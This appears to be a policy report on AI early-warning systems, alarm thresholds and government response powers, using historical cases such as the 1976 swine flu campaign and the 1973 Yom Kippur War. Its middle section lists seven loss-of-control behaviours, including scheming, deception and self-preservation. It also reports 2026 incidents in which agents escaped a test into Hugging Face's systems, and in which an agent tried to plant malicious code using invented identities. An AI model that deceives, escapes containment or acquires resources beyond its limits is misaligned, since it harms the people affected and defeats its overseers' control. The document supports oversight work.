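In February 1976, laboratories identified an unusual flu virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Nobody found it in the surrounding towns. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of what followed, as Sencer was head of the CDC at the time.

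The government had to decide quickly. Vaccine makers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they couldn't resume production for several months. The CDC recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and offering it to everyone. Its memo argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

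By the cost-loss rule, this was a reasonable bet. The budget was $137 million. If the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, the campaign would pay for itself by preventing $6.9 billion of harm:

$137 million ÷ 2% = $6.9 billion

The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Meanwhile, doctors noticed what looked like extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. In February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the episode led to a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

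The budget left out most of the harm the false alarm caused. A full estimate of C would have included the side effects and the people who would refuse vaccines in later years. Nobody could have predicted either precisely, but officials could have allowed for the chance that a new vaccine given to tens of millions of people would hurt some of them.

They had also combined two decisions with different deadlines. Because of the roosters, they had to decide at once whether to make the vaccine, but they could have decided later whether to inject it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested stockpiling it. Other officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. This was a serious objection, because even at the campaign's pace most Americans would have waited months. But every week without a case outside Fort Dix made waiting safer. Sencer and Millar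 still defend the decision and argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact.

### The warning Israel dismissed in 1973

Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973. About 80% of its army were reservists, and it needed at least two days' notice to call them up. Military intelligence had promised five or six days, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join. Israel's intelligence chiefs believed the two countries wouldn't start a war they would lose, and explained away evidence that didn't fit. When one of their analysts took the king's warning seriously, a superior called him an "alarmist".

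A spy's firm warning reached Israel ten hours before the attack on 6 October 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. The call-up began about five hours after the warning, and the first reservists were only just arriving at their bases when the fighting started. Israel lost 2,688 lives in the war (Spinder, 2016, *The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973*), though an earlier call-up would not have saved all of them.

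After the king's visit, the defence minister still doubted that war was coming, but as a small precaution he sent an extra armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, which doubled the number of Israeli tanks facing Syria. He would have had no reason to send it if he had acted only on warnings he believed. Brookings credits the move with saving the day there.

### What the two mistakes would cost in AI

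If an AI agency wrongly decides that a model is dangerous, the developer loses sales while it waits. Users lose whatever the model would have done for them, including security teams that would have used it to find and fix flaws. Rivals with similar models may come under pressure to delay them too. If the rivals are abroad and can ignore the agency, they gain customers instead, and the delayed company may be tempted to rush its next round of testing.

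The agency would also lose credibility. Unlike tornado warnings, which go to millions of people who barely know how many are false, warnings about AI would go first to a few ministers and executives who would remember each one, and companies that had lost money would remind them. Two or three expensive false alarms could end the scheme.

After a miss, hospitals could lose their computer systems for weeks, or worse. Defenders would lose months they could have used to prepare. The government would probably then pass hurried laws, and people would have good reason to doubt the agency the next time it called a model safe.

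The case for a low threshold is that these losses can be many times larger than the cost of a delay. Speed strengthens the case, because an agency that waits for proof may not get it until the attacks have begun. Employ America made a similar argument about interest rates when the Sahm rule signalled a recession in 2024. It argued that a central bank that wants to prevent a recession should prefer an indicator with some false positives, because if it waits until it is certain, it will be too late to prevent one.

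One argument against a low threshold is that if severe events are rare, the agency could use up its staff and goodwill on false leads before a real one arrived. The swine flu campaign also shows that a response can itself do harm. For AI, an emergency order could stop hospitals from using a model they had come to depend on.

Developers can't settle the question alone, because they bear most of the cost of a delay and little of the damage from an attack. Suppose a delay costs a company $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm. For society, the threshold is 1%. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold is:

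$100 million ÷ $1 billion = 10%

At a probability of 5%, the company would release the model and the public would want it to wait, even if both were honest and did the arithmetic correctly.

Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish the probability and let each user decide what to do. An AI agency could do this too, if it could estimate the probability. A hospital with old computers might act at 2%, and a bank with a strong security team at 10%.

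### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

Richardson points out that the cost-loss rule assumes people care only about their average costs over many decisions. An orchard owner who loses one crop can make up for it over the next ten years. A government may face a catastrophic AI attack only once, and the people it kills gain nothing from money saved in years without an attack. A government could reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid such an attack, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

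The rule also offers only two choices, to act or not, and so leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new open-weight model would do $1 billion of harm, and that giving up the model for good would cost $300 million. The threshold is 30%, so the rule favours release. But suppose another month of testing would cost $20 million and settle the question:

| Choice | Expected cost |
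| --- | --- |
| Release now | 5% × $1 billion = $50 million |
| Never release | $300 million |
| Test for a month, then decide | $20 million + 5% × $300 million = $35 million |

Testing before release is the least harmful choice because the developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release. Real tests are imperfect, which makes a month of testing less valuable, and if testers keep asking for another month, the harm from the delay will eventually exceed the benefit.

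Unknown probabilities are a harder problem. Weather forecasters can correct their probabilities by checking thousands of old forecasts against what happened. For AI, one expert might put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 10%, with no record to show whose judgement is better. If the threshold is 1%, they will disagree about what to do.

Their disagreement doesn't justify doing nothing. An official who finds the two experts equally believable should use the average, about 5%, which is well above the threshold. Officials can also ask whether anyone has good grounds to say the probability is below 1%, instead of asking for the exact figure.

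This reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would support spending $1 billion, and it is easy to invent many such disasters. An agency should therefore ask for some evidence specific to the danger, such as a test in which a model completed most of the steps of an attack. It should also account for how its own response could go wrong.

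### Why cheap responses allow earlier alarms

An agency doesn't have to choose one threshold for everything, because each response has its own cost. These figures are invented, but they show how widely the thresholds can differ for the same possible attack:

| Response | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act when the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install security updates faster | $4 million | $1 billion | 0.4% |
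| Add security staff at hospitals and utilities for a month | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| Delay the model's release for a month | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Withdraw the model for good | $4 billion | $8 billion | 50% |

With the indicators from the earlier example, faster updates are always worth having, since the probability is 0.5% even when the first indicator gives no signal. One signal raises the probability to 7.5%, which is enough to justify the extra staff. Two signals raise it to 25% and justify a delay. Only three signals would justify withdrawing the model.

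The first alarm can therefore be set to go off at weak signs of danger, because a false one leads only to a month of overtime. If the only possible response were to withdraw the model, the agency would have to wait for much stronger evidence, and it would miss more events. A small response can also improve the evidence. If a second team repeats a worrying test with its own tools, officials may learn within days whether to take stronger action.

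The costs of cheap responses accumulate. A hospital that receives 20 warnings a month will stop reading them carefully, so the agency should count its readers' time as part of the cost. The table also treats each response as if it were the only one. If the extra staff meant that a delay could prevent only $4 billion of harm instead of $5 billion, the threshold for the delay would rise from 20% to 25%, and two signals would barely reach it.

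## How does a warning lead to action?

An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. Officials received good warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and again in early 2020, in time to use them, but did too little.

### Two warnings that stalled

Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, worried about lenders who pushed expensive mortgages on people with poor credit. He privately urged the chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into those lenders that shared a parent company with a bank. Greenspan opposed the idea, and later said that it would have taken a huge effort and might have made such loans harder to get. Gramlich dropped the matter without taking it to the full board.

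Congress had authorised the Federal Reserve in 1994 to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. Gramlich's warning was less clear than it looks now, because he was worried about families losing their homes and didn't predict the collapse of large banks. Still, the warning stalled with one person, who never had to record a decision or explain it.

On 30 January 2020 WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, its highest alarm under the International Health Regulations. Outside China there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths. Every health ministry knew of the declaration, but it didn't oblige any of them to order tests or prepare hospitals. Many governments waited to see what would happen, and the independent panel that later reviewed the pandemic called February a "lost month".

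South Korea did better because it had prepared a response. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it created a fast way to approve tests in an emergency. Its officials met test makers on 27 January, three days before WHO's declaration, and approved the first test eight days after the meeting.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from warning to action into detection, escalation and response. Gramlich's warning failed at escalation. The COVID-19 warning had passed detection and escalation by the end of January 2020, but it failed at response.

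### One cyber finding, from test to repair

In 2024 researchers proposed a procedure for handling warnings about dangerous AI capabilities in the United States. They borrowed it from software security, where people who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

The procedure has three roles. A finder, which could be the developer, an outside tester or a government institute, discovers the capability. A coordinator, ideally a government office, sorts the reports and passes on the serious ones. Defenders then reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies and other businesses, such as laboratories that make DNA to order.

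Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and discovers that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls water pumps. The timings here are invented:

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Developer (finder) | Discovers the capability |
| 2 | Developer | Reports it and tightens security around the model's weights |
| 5 | Coordinator | Judges the report serious and sends it to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
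| 19 | CISA (defender) | Confirms the result and briefs the White House |
| 90 | Developer, CISA and software makers | Finish using the model to find flaws and writing fixes |
| 180 | Water utilities | Finish installing the fixes |

The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, so if the developer releases the model on day 60, an open-weight model with the same skill could appear between about day 180 and day 270. The utilities would finish just in time. If officials learned of the capability only on the release date, the same work would last until day 240, and attackers could have had the skill for two months by then. In the researchers' example, a foreign rival takes a year to catch up, which now looks optimistic.

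The procedure could stall at several points. A developer might withhold a report because it fears leaks or legal trouble. Testers could break secrecy laws by showing that a model can work out classified facts about nuclear weapons. The researchers therefore wanted Congress to strengthen reporting duties and give the coordinator a protected way to receive reports.

Sorting the reports would also be hard without agreed definitions. Many of the 66 experts the researchers interviewed said that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions might lead companies to send the coordinator many trivial reports to protect themselves, or to hold back a serious one.

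For some dangers, there is also no agency clearly responsible for responding. CISA can take a report about hacking, and the health department can take one about a virus, but the coordinator might understand a report that a model is deceiving its own developer and still have nobody to send it to.

### Seven behaviours and six warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* deals with that kind of danger. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, in which analysts list possible signs in advance and then look for evidence of each one. The institute uses the word "indicator" for a type of behaviour, not for a number that someone measures repeatedly. It lists seven:

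- **Scheming:** the model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works on its operators to escape their control.
- **Deception:** it makes people believe something false, by lying or by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid being shut down, corrected or replaced.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or help beyond its limits.
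- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it learned a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations.
- **Drift:** its good behaviour gradually weakens while people are using it.

The warning level depends mainly on where people have seen these behaviours and how often:

| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None, even in research |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
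| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; deliberate concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, fixes don't work, and the harm is large |

The institute reports that all seven behaviours have appeared in both experiments and real products, which puts AI past Level 1. The incidents of 2026 are harder to assign to a level. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article by a former head of CISA, describes two of them. In one, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions inside Hugging Face's systems before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realise its agents were responsible. In the other, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and invented identities to trick a person into running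 it.

The Hugging Face breach began in a test but ended in another company's live systems, so it could count as research or as real use. The Anthropic case clearly involved deception and probably manipulation, and the attempt to run code on somebody else's computer was arguably an attempt to acquire resources. Three behaviours in one case is one of the four items under Level 4, but the definition doesn't specify whether one item is enough.

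| How officials read the definitions | Level for 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An escape from a test is still research | 2 |
| An escape into live systems is an incident in real use | 3 |
| The same, and one item under Level 4 is enough | 4 |

Level 3 seems most sensible. The owner of a hacked server doesn't care whether the attack began as a test, and several developers' models have escaped in similar ways. But neither incident did serious harm, and it would be odd to put them one step below a complete loss of control. Reasonable officials could still choose 2 or 4, and those levels should lead to very different responses.

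"Widespread" has no numerical threshold either. Some researchers think it possible that a thousand test escapes happened in the summer of 2026. That might count as widespread, but it could also be a tiny share of all agent tests. The level can rise because people search harder, and it can hardly ever return to 0 because researchers deliberately try to provoke these behaviours.

The United States had a similar problem with its terrorism alerts. From 2002 it used a five-colour scale, and in nine years the national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours. The scale also gave ordinary people little guidance on what to do, and the government replaced it in 2011. The institute promises later publications on how to reduce the risks, but until each of its levels has actions and a responsible official assigned to it, a move from 3 to 4 would mostly produce news coverage.

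### Three ways to tie a response to a warning

A government could make the response automatic, publish a guide that officials must follow or explain why not, or leave them free to decide.

Automatic triggers are most useful for preventing delay. In the 1980s, American regulators put off closing failing savings banks, which made the eventual losses much larger. In 1991 Congress passed a law specifying what regulators must do as a bank's capital falls. If capital drops to 2% of assets, they must normally take over the bank within 90 days. This legal duty makes it harder for the bank's lobbyists to persuade regulators to wait.

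But an automatic response depends on the quality of its indicator. Bank capital is a lagging indicator, since it falls after bad loans have already caused damage, and the 1991 law didn't prevent heavy losses after 2008. Banks also have a strong reason to stay just above each threshold. A regulator let IndyMac backdate $18 million in capital, which kept the bank in the healthiest category. False alarms are expensive too. If Congress had adopted Sahm's plan for automatic payments, the government would have sent households recession payments in 2024, when there was no recession.

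A published guide lets officials overrule the indicator but not ignore it. Bank regulators use the countercyclical buffer in roughly this way. Britain has a simpler rule for inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do. Greenspan might still have rejected Gramlich's idea under such a rule, but the board and the public would have seen his reasons. But officials may get used to writing the letter and stop treating it as a warning.

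The best argument for free judgement is that nobody can write rules for every kind of event. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

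The former CISA head's proposal relies on judgement but sets a weekly schedule. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for them was and what to do if it was true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests or call an emergency response.

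The named official is the strongest part of this plan, since a warning can't get lost between departments if one person must answer for it. The weekly question is riskier, because a group that has to describe the most dangerous plausible explanation every week will always find one, and its reader may learn to skim. The companies taking part would also help to judge their own models. The council should therefore state how probable it thinks each explanation is, and check a year later how often it was right.

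These approaches work well together if each one suits how disruptive the response would be. Suppose a model breaks into a hardened test network in at least half of its attempts. That result could automatically trigger a repeat test by a second team within a week. A published guide could recommend delaying the model's release by a month, and a minister who disagreed would have to give reasons to Parliament, in secret if necessary. Officials would need discretion to respond to events nobody had foreseen, such as an agent that starts sending instructions to another company's agents.

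### What American preparedness still lacks

Wasil and colleagues examined US preparedness for three hypothetical emergencies: a company loses control of an AI system that speeds up its own development, a foreign government steals a powerful model's weights, and people strip the safeguards from an open-weight model to make biological weapons. They worked through how officials would find out and what they could do. A thought exercise like this can't show how likely these events are, but it is a good way to find missing steps.

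In the emergency that begins with faster AI research, the developer's own researchers see the danger first. Some of them want to alert the government but don't know whom to call. Even if they reach a junior official, senior officials may not understand why faster AI research threatens national security. In the other two emergencies, officials have few options once the weights have spread, so nearly all the useful work has to happen before then.

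The gaps look like this two years later:

| Stage | Gap in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Developers had to report formal safety tests, but not worrying signs they noticed elsewhere | No general federal law requires either, though some developers give outside testers access |
| Escalation | Staff might not know whom to tell, and senior officials might not see the danger | A defence official is designing a process for incident reports, but nobody clearly handles warnings about AI-accelerated research |
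| Response | Few plans and little practice | Companies have voluntary federal guidance on incidents, but the public record shows no government plan with set triggers |

The legal detection gap has grown since President Trump revoked the reporting order, but in practice officials may learn more than they did in 2024 because companies now publish more about incidents. The government may also have classified plans.

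Several of the 2024 recommendations would be cheap. An official could interview researchers at the three to five leading developers every month and ask which new ability worried them most. The government could add people trained to recognise an AI emergency to an existing hotline. Inspectors based at the companies, as at American nuclear power stations, would cost more but would depend less on someone deciding to call.

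Drills would probably reveal the most for the money. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on a loss of control and found that policymakers and technical experts had very different ideas of what it would involve. It is better to discover such differences in a drill than in the first 48 hours of a real emergency, when Wasil and colleagues would want officials to halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring the right experts together.

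### Who could act now

If a worrying test result arrived tomorrow, officials in Brussels would have the clearest legal powers:

| | What officials can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Test models that companies share; order federal civilian agencies to fix their own systems; warn everyone else | No general law lets an agency block a model's release |
| Britain | Test models that companies share; warn businesses; make emergency regulations in a severe crisis | Developers can refuse tests, and most of the leading ones are abroad |
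| EU | Demand documents; test models; require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; impose fines | Purely internal models are mostly outside the law, and nobody can recall downloaded weights |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order federal civilian agencies to fix a dangerous software flaw within days, but it can only advise a private hospital to do so. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, and a president could try to do so again. A company might challenge this in court, because earlier administrations had used that power mainly for limited surveys of the defence industry.

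British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if a serious emergency is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. This power might help after an AI attack on hospitals, but it would be hard to justify using it because of one test result. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The committee could give the AI Security Institute a clear place to send a warning, but it wouldn't give the institute new power over companies.

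The EU AI Act has something close to a formal alarm. An independent panel of scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office may then investigate and, if it finds a serious risk, require the company to reduce it or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office doesn't have to act on an alert. Alerts would be much harder to ignore if the office had to answer each one in writing within a fixed time.

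### Warning other countries

An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and the country it enters may not know whether the intrusion is an accident or an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick message could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even if it came too late to stop the break-in.

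On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Six days later both governments confirmed they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House's summary of the deal doesn't define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

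In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet.

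In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems. An AI agreement could list events in the same way, starting with an AI agent entering the other country's critical infrastructure without being instructed to. It should also name an office that must answer at any hour. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

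Even a well-designed channel would leave out most early warnings, because it covers incidents and neither government has much reason to tell its main rival that one of its companies has built a model with a dangerous new capability. Accident reports can also reveal what a model can do, so the most useful messages may be short ones in which a government says whose agent was involved, that nobody ordered the action, and how to stop it.

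Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has indicated that the compact should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could therefore go another year without a legal power to access the models it is worried about.

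The United States is the main obstacle to binding rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI. But the US has already accepted the idea of reporting incidents to China, so disclosure may be the easiest part of the compact to agree on. Britain could start with a one-page incident form and a list of contacts who can be reached by phone. G20 members could test both in a drill before they resolve their disagreement about global rules.
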